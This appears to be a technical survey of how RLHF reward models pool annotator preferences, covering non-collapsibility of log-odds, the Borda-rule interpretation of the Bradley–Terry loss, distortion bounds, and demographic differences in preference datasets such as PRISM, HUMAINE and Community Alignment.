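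Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Odds Ratios are far from “portable”*, rejected this and reported evidence that odds ratios do not carry over. The algebra of Doi and colleagues holds the odds ratio fixed and shows that the risk ratio then changes with the baseline risk. Holding the risk ratio fixed would make the odds ratio change instead, so the algebra doesn't show which one stays constant in real patients. Their data don't show this either, because they combined trials of unrelated treatments, and each treatment's odds ratio could vary with baseline risk without any overall pattern appearing. Even if a treatment had the same conditional odds ratio in every patient, the marginal one would still depend on who was in the trial.

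A conditional odds ratio estimated in one population may not hold in another. Jansen and colleagues point out that an odds ratio adjusted for some characteristics is still averaged over the ones left out, and the mix of these may differ between populations. Every odds ratio is conditional on some factors and marginal over others. For example, the "marginal" result of a trial in one city is conditional on the city, the year and the enrolment rules, and a "conditional" result for women over 60 averages over smokers and non-smokers.

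The same is true of rewards. A pooled reward is conditional on which annotators the company hired, the instructions it gave them and the languages they read. A reward for one labelled group, such as women under 30, averages over everything else on which those women disagree. As people are divided into ever finer groups, the groups become more consistent and their log-odds grow, so the division doesn't lead to a true strength of preference. An annotator who always makes the same choice has infinite log-odds, whether the two responses differ by a comma or by a dangerous falsehood.

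### What prediction, ranking and training ask

The probability that a random annotator prefers A to B is marginal, while the strength of that preference for a member of a given group is conditional. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines both kinds of probability. It gives each annotator a personal Bradley–Terry model for the conditional probability, then averages over annotators to get the marginal one.

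If annotators compared only A and B, the pooled gap is an unbiased answer to the marginal question, and Greenland and colleagues' defence of the marginal odds ratio applies fully. But the gap of 0.20 through the essay answers neither question, because 73% of annotators prefer A and each of them does so by 1. It correctly measures a different effect. When a random annotator is choosing, replacing B with A raises the odds of beating the essay by a factor of about 1.2. The bias comes from reading this gap as a preference for A over B, which is how a Bradley–Terry reward uses it.

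The fitted gap of 0.71, from comparing all three pairs equally often, is harder to defend because it is a compromise between incompatible answers, and its meaning depends on the comparison design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that pooled comparisons in general recover a score that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the label model and loss, rather than a neutral human preference.

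Developers use rewards for at least three purposes, which don't all require the same quantity. Predicting the next annotator's choice is a marginal problem, since nobody knows who that annotator will be. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models by their accuracy and calibration on comparisons not used in training, and by their effect on the trained model. It also recommends against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. Calibration means that responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time.

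Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem in the essay example. The fitted reward ranks A first, the essay second and B last. Predictions from this ranking are right 59% of the time, which is the best any model could do without knowing who is choosing. Checking each pair's calibration would reveal the error, because the model gives A a 67% chance of beating B and A wins 73% of the time. But even a model that predicted 73% would be right only for a user whose group is unknown. If that figure averages 96% in one group and 50% in another, it is a poor prediction for a user whose group is known.

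Ranking responses by popularity is marginal too, and for two responses it needs only the sign of the pooled gap. Ranking them by average strength of preference can give a different order. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A by 1 and the other 25% prefer B by 4. A wins 55% of the time, so the pooled gap is +0.21, but the average gap is −0.25. The example of drugs X and Y has the same conflict, with people's risks in place of their preferences.

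The two questions are easiest to confuse in policy training. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the pooled gap is 1, and β, the penalty for moving away from that policy, is also 1. The trained model then produces A 73% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times as often as B, which no longer matches that share. Training now uses the gap as a measure of how much better A is.

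Two strongly opposed groups can cancel out to a pooled gap near zero, and the pooled vote doesn't show how strong each group's preference is. A developer who concludes from that gap that the choice hardly matters to anyone has mistaken a marginal number for a conditional one.

### Strength or consistency

So far, the conditional gap has stood for how strongly people in a group prefer a response. The medical analogy fails here because a trial records whether a patient died, and a death means the same thing whatever scale the analyst uses to describe how often deaths occur. In preference data, the quantity of interest is the strength of the preference, which nobody records. Analysts use the Bradley–Terry model to infer it from how often people choose a response.

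Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the limits of this inference explicit. In their model, the utility of a response at the moment of choice is its reward plus random noise, and a number q sets the size of the noise:

P(i preferred to j) = σ( (r_i − r_j) / q )

Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale q leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. We can therefore estimate the reward gap divided by q from people's choices, but not the gap itself. Khorasani and colleagues let q vary between prompts, and the same algebra applies if it varies between people.

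A group with log-odds of 6 picks the less popular response about once in 400 choices. Compared with a group at log-odds of 1 and q = 1, its members might care six times as much (a gap of 6 with q = 1), or they could care equally but choose more consistently (a gap of 1 with q = 1/6).

Sociologists call a closely related problem rescaling, and Karlson and colleagues identify it with non-collapsibility. A coefficient in a logistic model is, in effect, divided by the spread of whatever the model leaves out. When a developer pools annotators, the differences between them add to that spread, and the gaps between estimated strengths shrink as if every annotator had become less consistent.

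*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example of two improvements that people prefer about equally consistently, though one matters much more. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value.

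They therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, across more than 25,000 pairs. One of the higher amounts was 6.34, for replacing a bare error message with a full answer about data structures, and one of the lower was 0.13, for choosing between two accurate explanations of the nuclear family. The labellers reported that giving an amount took only about 6 to 10% longer than picking a winner. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices.

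The experiment is weaker evidence than the example. Whitfill and Slocum tested the models on the kind of label that only one of them had learned from, and rewards learned from choices aren't in units of payment. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in each choice but allows the gaps to have any distribution across pairs. The payments can therefore have a non-logistic distribution without contradicting the model, though Whitfill and Slocum count this against it.

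*ResponseRank* (2025) defends the more common reading. It argues that larger utility differences push choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so the probabilities contain information about strength, and that training would struggle to produce good policies if the learned differences were arbitrary. Both points are reasonable, since people probably do waver less when they care more, and even a loose relationship would make the size of a reward gap useful. But people can also choose consistently because a difference is easy to see, as the spelling mistake is.

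### Comparing strengths between people

Even if a log-odds gap of 2 means twice as strong a preference as a gap of 1 for any one person, comparing two people requires a further assumption about how noisy each person's choices are. Suppose one annotator prefers A by 2 and another prefers B by 1, both with noise q = 1. They pick A 88% and 27% of the time, and the average gap is 0.5 in A's favour. If the second annotator instead prefers B by 3 with noise q = 3, that annotator still picks A 27% of the time, but the average gap is 0.5 in B's favour.

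The choices are the same in both cases, so more data on them could not distinguish the cases, even if the dataset identified both annotators and repeated the comparison thousands of times. The sign of the average preference depends on how the analyst relates one person's units to another's. Setting q to 1 for everyone means assuming that people who are equally consistent care equally.

Asking about money replaces this assumption with the assumption that a dollar matters equally to everyone. A rich labeller may offer more for an improvement than a poor labeller who cares about it more. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's answers by the standard deviation of those answers, because multiplying one person's utility by a constant doesn't change that person's choices. But when an analyst averages over several people, each constant sets how much that person counts. Equal standard deviations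 make someone with mild opinions on everything count as much as someone with strong ones. Their theory avoids this problem by treating the target as the developer's own preference, but the problem remains when labellers want different things.

Health economists face this problem too, and they deal with it by convention. Jansen and colleagues average benefits measured in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. Averaging them gives a year of good health the same value whoever gains it. People can object to that convention, but it is explicit. A reward in log-odds contains a similar convention that nobody chose.

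The marginal win probability doesn't require strengths to be comparable between annotators. For the two annotators above, it is 57% whether the second has a gap of −1 or −3, because it depends only on their choices. A developer does assume comparable strengths when they convert the 57% into a reward gap of 0.30 and train a model on it as a measure of how much better A is.

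## Whose preferences decide what the pooled reward ranks first?

When annotators disagree, a single reward function can't put everyone's favourite response first. A developer who fits one with the Bradley–Terry loss has in effect chosen a voting rule, perhaps unintentionally. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for combining preferences. If the reward model is flexible enough, the Bradley–Terry loss implements the Borda rule, which ranks each response by its Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

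### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same source, which supplies response z with probability D(z). The average loss is

−Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P̄(y beats z) · log σ(r_y − r_z)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward r_y is zero:

D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [ σ(r_y − r_z) − P̄(y beats z) ] = 0

Dividing by D(y) and moving the win probabilities to the other side gives

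Borda score of y = Σ_z D(z) · σ(r_y − r_z)

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of each response's reward, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores.

Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to Zermelo's work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the result in nearly the form above, where the probabilities can come from any population. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, treating the annotator's identity as one kind of hidden context.

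The proof needs independent sampling from one source, unlimited data, an unrestricted reward for each response, and the same mix of annotators on every pair. The loss must also have a minimum at finite rewards, and it has none if one response wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards, and show that the ranking still follows the Borda scores when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

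The theorem covers DPO too, with the policy's implied reward in place of a fitted one.

### Compromise responses

Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options over those with deep support. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The Borda scores below assume that the developer samples the three lengths equally often, and they count a response's comparison with itself as a tie.

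| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Mildly likes medium | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

The medium length has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Against a short summary, a medium one gets 73% of the votes from users who like long summaries and 73% from those who mildly like medium ones. Users who like short summaries almost always vote the other way, but they make up only a third of the population. Against a long summary, the users who like short summaries and those who like long ones swap roles.

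The medium summary beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, and this win rate depends on how decisively people choose. It would rise to 59% if every reward in the table were doubled, and fall to 48% if every reward were halved, which would put the medium summary last. Average reward ranks the medium summary last in all three cases.

Shirali and colleagues also trained small policies in a simulated setting with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. The ideal responses for three types of user were at positions −10, 0 and 10. The average reward was highest near −10 and 10, but DPO ranked responses near 0 highest, and its ranking largely followed the Borda scores.

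Someone who cares about the worst-off users might deliberately choose the compromise, the medium summary, because it gives every type a reward of 1, while either alternative gives 4 to one type and 0 to the others. Halpern and colleagues report the usual criticism of such compromises, which is that a response many people find merely acceptable can beat a distinctive one that some love and others dislike. Users with strong and unusual tastes lose out when this happens.

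Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by showing that if annotators always pick the response they like more, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the annotators' own rankings. The score rises when a response moves up someone's ranking, but not when that person only comes to like it more strongly than the response ranked next.

They also give conditions under which the Borda score and the average reward rank responses the same way. The two rankings match, for example, if each annotator's departures from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same normal distribution for every response. The rankings can differ even when, in every possible pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average reward.

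### Dependence on the alternatives

A Borda score measures how often a response beats the alternatives the developer sampled, so changing those alternatives can change the winner. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user rate three responses, P, Q and R.

| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
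| Q | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Suppose P and Q appear in the data equally often. Q has the highest Borda score if R makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but P does if R makes up 4%. Neither type likes R best, and the average reward ranks Q first in both cases.

Q beats P 50.2% of the time, but P does better against R, winning 57% of the time to Q's 52%. Once R makes up about 3.7% of the sample, P's advantage against R outweighs Q's narrow lead, and the pooled reward ranks P above Q.

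Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises especially naturally with language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. How often an answer appears then reflects how responses were sampled and filtered as much as anyone's preferences. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes a weighted loss in which a response counts for less if many others are similar to it. This protects the reward from near-duplicates, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

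Shirali and colleagues looked for such effects in real data, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The researchers divided the respondents into Republican-leaning (45%), Democratic-leaning (48%) and neither (7%), and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it.

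When all answers were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republican-leaning respondents, had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change which one had the highest Borda score.

When the analysis was repeated for 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in the sampling could alter the ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136. The required change was often modest, typically 23% of the sampling probability. But the Borda score and the average reward agreed on most questions, probably because the political groups often gave similar answers.

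The surveys are indirect evidence about reward models, because respondents described their own plans and opinions and did not judge what a chatbot should say to other people. They also did not compare the answers in pairs, so the win probabilities come from a model, which treats differences between members of the same political group as noise in a shared reward. The results show that real distributions of opinion can be close enough for sampling to matter, but they do not show how often this happens in preference datasets.

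### Strong minorities

With only two responses, no other responses can affect the ranking, but the pooled gap and the average gap can still have opposite signs, as they did for the 75% majority in the previous section. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B by a reward gap of 1, while the other 30% prefer B. The table shows results for different strengths of the minority's preference.

| Minority's gap for A over B | Share of votes for A | Pooled gap | Average gap |
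|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 54.8% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 52.6% | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| −6 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −1.10 |
| −60 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −17.30 |

At a gap of −6, the minority already picks B more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference adds almost no votes for B. The average gap turns negative once the minority's gap falls below −2.33, but the minority would have to grow to about 32% of annotators to change the pooled winner.

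Shirali and colleagues give a more lopsided example, in which 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The gap between the two responses is 0.5 for the majority and −10.5 for the minority. The offensive response wins 56% of the votes, although the average gap favours the other response by 0.6. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example are in the same position as this minority.

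Siththaranjan and colleagues think giving more weight to extreme preferences would help in the Pell Grant case, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If developers maximised the average reward, a small group with very large rewards could decide every response. As the previous section explained, a log-odds gap of −6 may also reflect consistent choices more than strong feelings.

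Two objectives can compete in the same way as two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, separately and together, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the combined model's result to the Borda rule, under which a harmful answer can come out ahead if it is helpful enough. But many ways of combining the labels would produce an intermediate figure, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the Borda rule from the alternatives.

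### Average reward as a standard

Shirali and colleagues begin their argument for the average reward by noting that the zero of each person's reward scale is arbitrary. Choice data cannot determine that zero, so a rule for combining rewards should not depend on it.

Many rules fail this test, including one that picks the response with the best outcome for the worst-off type. In the summary example, this rule picks the medium length, whose lowest reward is 1. If we add 10 to every reward for the users who like long summaries and for those who mildly like medium ones, everyone still makes the same choices, but the rule now picks the short summary, whose lowest reward is 4.

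To state the condition generally, let r be the list of all types' rewards for one response, and let f(r) be the combined reward. For any list of constants c, the trained policy stays the same only if

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = f(r₂) − f(r₁)

Setting c = −r₁ shows that the combined gap depends only on the difference r₂ − r₁. Adding two differences therefore adds their combined gaps. If f is also continuous, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. Weighting everyone equally gives the average reward. Shirali and colleagues think any other weights would need a strong justification, although they accept that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

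The theorem is stated for rankings, but a ranking alone doesn't force f to be affine. For example, the exponential of the average reward ranks responses the same way as the average does. Requiring the same policy does force f to be affine, because the policy depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their signs.

The theorem also covers only rules that score each response from its own rewards. It does not cover the Borda score, which uses the rewards of the alternatives, or a rule that minimises the largest regret across types. Regret is how far a response falls short of a type's favourite, so the constants cancel. In the summary example, this rule picks the medium length, where the largest regret is 3 instead of 4. The argument therefore rules out some forms of concern for the worst-off, but not all.

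A more practical objection is that anonymous choices don't reveal the average reward. In one proof, Shirali and colleagues take any population, multiply its rewards by a large number, and add enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. Suppose 1% of annotators prefer A by 100 and the rest are indifferent. The average gap is 1, but A wins only 50.5% of the time. If the 1% instead prefer B by 100, the average gap is −1 and A wins 49.5% of the time. Scaling the rewards further and adding more indifferent people brings both populations closer to an even split, so no fixed amount of data is enough to tell the sign of the average in every case.

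### Borda, majorities and group shares

The Borda rule has the advantage of needing only the votes, but it can fail to rank first a response that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order K, L, M, and the other 40% rank them L, M, K. They always choose according to their rankings and compare all pairs equally often. K beats both L and M by 60 to 40. But L beats M every time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons overall, against 60% for K. The fitted reward therefore ranks L first, about 0.31 above K.

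Supporters of the Borda rule can argue that everyone ranks L first or second, while 40% of people rank K last. Supporters of majority rule can argue that M shouldn't affect the choice between K and L. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out another known weakness of the Borda rule, that it can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer M to L, L would win only 40% of its comparisons and K would come first.

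A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority vote. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF ranks such a response first under conditions that often hold in practice. Datasets usually contain one label per comparison, so one response wins each recorded pair outright. The Borda score then counts how many opponents a response defeats, so a response that defeats all of them comes first.

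Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects already process their labels this way.

The result for single labels is weaker than it may sound, because the "majority" for each pair is one person. In the example with K, L and M, a randomly chosen annotator would pick L over K 40% of the time, and the dataset would record that as a win for L. Collecting more labels per pair fixes this, but taking the majority discards the size of the disagreement, so a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as a unanimous vote. A minority of 30% has no effect on a two-way contest. Majority rule also produces no consistent ranking when the majorities form a cycle.

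Xiao and colleagues also argue that a language model shouldn't aim to pick a winner, since it can give different responses on different occasions. They propose that the model's distribution over responses should treat subgroups fairly even when no Bradley–Terry model fits the population, a requirement they call group preference matching. In the simplest case, if 60% of people want only A and 40% want only B, the model would produce A 60% of the time. They show that RLHF doesn't meet this requirement.

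Matching guarantees minorities a share of responses and doesn't require data on how strongly anyone feels. But a user may get a response meant for a different group, and a group that wants false or abusive answers would also be entitled to its share. Matching suits questions of taste, such as the length of a summary, better than questions with a correct answer.

### The welfare lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how poorly a method can perform on average reward. They assume each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))), where k sets how decisively people choose. (They write β instead of k, but β here already stands for the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by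 the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 3 means the method can, in the worst case, lose two thirds of the achievable utility.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies only one comparison. Suppose k is 6 and about 3% of annotators have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for all others. The rest have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for all others. With the right balance between the two groups, every pair of responses splits exactly 50–50. A's average utility is about 0.029, roughly three times the 0.010 average for each of the others. But the votes don't distinguish A from the rest, so when there are many responses, a method that guesses will almost never pick it.

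Votes understate large differences in utility relative to small ones. Near an even split, a small difference in utility changes the chance of a vote at a rate of k/4 per unit, or 1.5 when k is 6. A difference of a whole unit changes it by only about 0.5, because the sigmoid flattens. The ratio of these two numbers is

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this value. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half its comparisons against any other permitted policy, achieves exactly this value. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this value.

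| k | Most lopsided possible choice | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true distortion is always higher than Nash learning's, and for large k it is at least about k, which is twice as high as Nash learning's. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

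When the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, while that of Nash learning doesn't change. With k = 6 again, suppose 99% of annotators have utilities of 1/6 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and the other 1% have utilities of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If C makes up 99.9% of the sampled responses, nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. B wins 1.24% of its comparisons with C and A wins 1.16%, so the pooled reward ranks B above A.

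Now suppose the reference policy produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. The limit on moving away from the reference policy rules out C, leaving A and B. RLHF shifts nearly all the probability to B, although 99% of annotators prefer A to B. The average utility of B is 0.01, while that of A is 0.165, about 16 times as high.

This example requires the sampled responses to differ greatly from those of the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when both come from the same distribution, which happens when developers sample the comparisons from the model they are about to train. If developers instead choose the two responses in a pair jointly, RLHF's distortion is unlimited for a fixed k under some designs.

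Distortion describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict the loss on a typical dataset. It also assumes that utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 mean the same thing for everyone. The comparison between methods is still informative because they all receive the same votes. Gölz and colleagues also apply this analysis to Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by fitting the same kind of model. They worry that showing new and highly ranked models more often could distort the site's ranking.

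### From the ranking to the policy

How much the ranking changes a trained policy's behaviour depends on the reward gap divided by β. When 70% of annotators prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 6, the pooled gap is 0.05 in A's favour. If β is 0.1, training makes A only about 1.6 times as likely as before relative to B. If the reference policy produced B ten times as often as A, the trained policy still produces B about six times as often. On a prompt where 95% of annotators prefer one response, the gap is about 3, and training with the same β multiplies the ratio of the preferred response to the other by about ten trillion.

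Pooling therefore weakens training on contested prompts, so the model's answers to them depend largely on the reference policy. That policy isn't neutral. It reflects the text and example answers used in earlier training, and the people who wrote those may differ from the annotators.

A smaller β removes this protection. At β = 0.01, the same gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 150, although A won only 51% of the votes. Strong optimisation concentrates the model's output on a few high-reward responses and amplifies majority views. Halpern and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "preference collapse".

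The summary example shows both effects. The table assumes a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often. The last row of the table averages the choices each type would make from all three lengths, with the probability of choosing a length proportional to the exponential of its reward.

| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
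| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.01 | 18% | 64% | 18% |
| Average reward, β = 1 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Average reward, β = 0.1 | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Matching each type's share | 39% | 22% | 39% |

With the pooled reward, the medium length has a win rate of just 50.3%, but its share of the model's output rises to nearly two thirds as β falls. The average reward almost eliminates the medium length at β = 0.1, even though a third of users like it best. A larger β would keep either policy closer to the reference, but if the developer uses the same β for all prompts, it would also weaken training on prompts where nearly everyone agrees.

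## How much do groups of annotators differ in real preference data?

The hypothetical fans and critics of the long essay differ by 6 on the log-odds scale. If real annotators differ much less, pooling does little harm. Two equal groups with reward gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 pick the favoured response 62% and 82% of the time, and pooling their choices gives an estimated gap about 6% below their average. With gaps of 0 and 2, which correspond to win rates of 50% and 88%, the estimate is a fifth below the average. So groups have to differ by tens of percentage points on the same pair before pooling weakens the result much.

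Most preference datasets can't show whether groups of annotators differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no record of who made which choice. Measuring disagreement requires several people to judge the same pair, and separating disagreement from noise requires the same people to judge that pair more than once.

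### Datasets that identify the annotators

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who described themselves in a survey, talked to language models and rated the answers. Each rating carries a pseudonymous identifier. *PRISM-X* (2026) adds that the participants came from 75 countries, and that the UK and US samples, with 300 people each, match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups' ratings in PRISM may differ because the groups asked about different things.

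Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected the Community Alignment dataset partly to fix this. Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), of the research recruitment company Prolific, describe HUMAINE in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Their participants chose a topic, talked to two anonymous chatbots at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

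Two other datasets concern safety. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides over 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 conversations, from large and diverse pools of raters. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

| Dataset | People | What they judged | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Answers in their own conversations, from 0 to 100 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Which of four answers is best | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
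| HUMAINE | 23,404 | Which of two chatbots did better | 1 |
| PluriHarms | 100 | Harmfulness of prompts, from 0 to 100 | About 100 |

### Age, politics, ethnicity and language

HUMAINE ranks 28 language models. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's overall rank with its rank in each demographic group, and found an average difference of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

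Differences in rank can exaggerate how much groups disagree, because many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable and a small change in strength could move one of them several places. Older participants declared more ties than the youngest group (12.5% against 9.7%), which suggests that age affects how decisively people choose as well as what they like.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of models that different groups rank in opposite orders. They grouped votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) by the language of the prompt, the only available indication of who was voting. For the five most disputed pairs, two randomly drawn language groups favoured opposite models 42 to 47% of the time.

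This statistic does not measure how strongly each group prefers one model over the other. In the most disputed pair, English speakers cast 54 votes and favoured Claude Opus 4, while Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers cast 32 in total and favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reported 46.7% is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), and it would be the same if every group had split 51 to 49. Only five of the votes came from Chinese speakers. If two models were equally good in every language, chance would put English on one side and the other three languages on the other about one time in eight, and Khalaf and colleagues had 253 pairs to search. Their held-out votes are better evidence of real differences, because a mix of models chosen to protect the worst-off language group improved that group's win rate on those votes.

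*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found a much larger difference between groups in sexism labels. The odds that Black annotators would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. The odds ratio for Latino annotators was 0.46, and differences by gender and age were not significant. But in the same analysis, the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and residual error together accounted for the other 8%.

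Non-collapsibility can reconcile these findings. The 5.5 is a conditional odds ratio, comparing annotators who label the same tweet. If the 92% comes from a standard logistic model with normally distributed tweet effects, the tweets' log-odds have a standard deviation of about 6, so for most tweets, one of the two labels is nearly certain. The attenuation formula then converts an odds ratio of 5.5 for a given tweet into roughly 1.6 across all tweets (an original calculation). Annotators' ethnicity could matter a great deal for borderline tweets and still have little effect on the overall share of tweets each group calls sexist.

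### Reward models and the groups they fit

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine public reward models on PRISM. They measured how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant who rated them, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table gives the difference for six of the nine personal attributes studied, with medians calculated from their results.

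| Attribute | Smallest difference (points) | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The difference between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and small groups produce extreme values by chance. This probably explains some of the result for religion. One model's difference of 10.1 points between religious groups was not statistically significant, while another's difference of 7.3 points between locations was far larger than chance would produce.

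Li and colleagues suggest that the labellers behind these reward models came disproportionately from certain regions. That may be right, but a group can show low agreement for several reasons. Its members may want something different, rate less consistently, or ask questions whose answers are harder to judge. The study also doesn't compare a pooled reward with rewards fitted to each group, because the developers had trained the models on other people's choices.

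The participants' stated priorities differ, which makes the first explanation more plausible. In the PRISM survey, Black and African participants tended to give more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation. Across the attributes, Li and colleagues found the clearest differences by religion, location and ethnicity.

### Differences between individuals

People in the same demographic group also disagree. Before collecting their dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, two responses leaned towards opposite poles of a cultural value dimension (such as traditional versus secular-rational), and a third was balanced. The fourth was a language model's default answer. Scores within every country were spread widely around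 the balanced position.

Some of that spread must be noise. Each participant saw only about seven prompts for each of the two dimensions in the main analysis, which dropped any prompt on which they chose the default answer. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey shows that people in the same country do not all share the same values, but the spread of its scores overstates how much individuals' values differ.

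*PEBS* measures individual differences more carefully by fitting a straight line for each of 1,394 raters, relating their ratings to the rewards given by a model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants. The line's offset is the person's rating for a response with a reward of zero, and its slope is the number of points their rating rises for each extra unit of reward. The offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale. Using personal lines, partly pulled towards the average, cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3.

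These differences persist over time. When the method learned from each person's earlier ratings and predicted their later ones, the error still fell by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% for a random split. When it predicted ratings in conversations it had not seen, the error fell by 5.9%.

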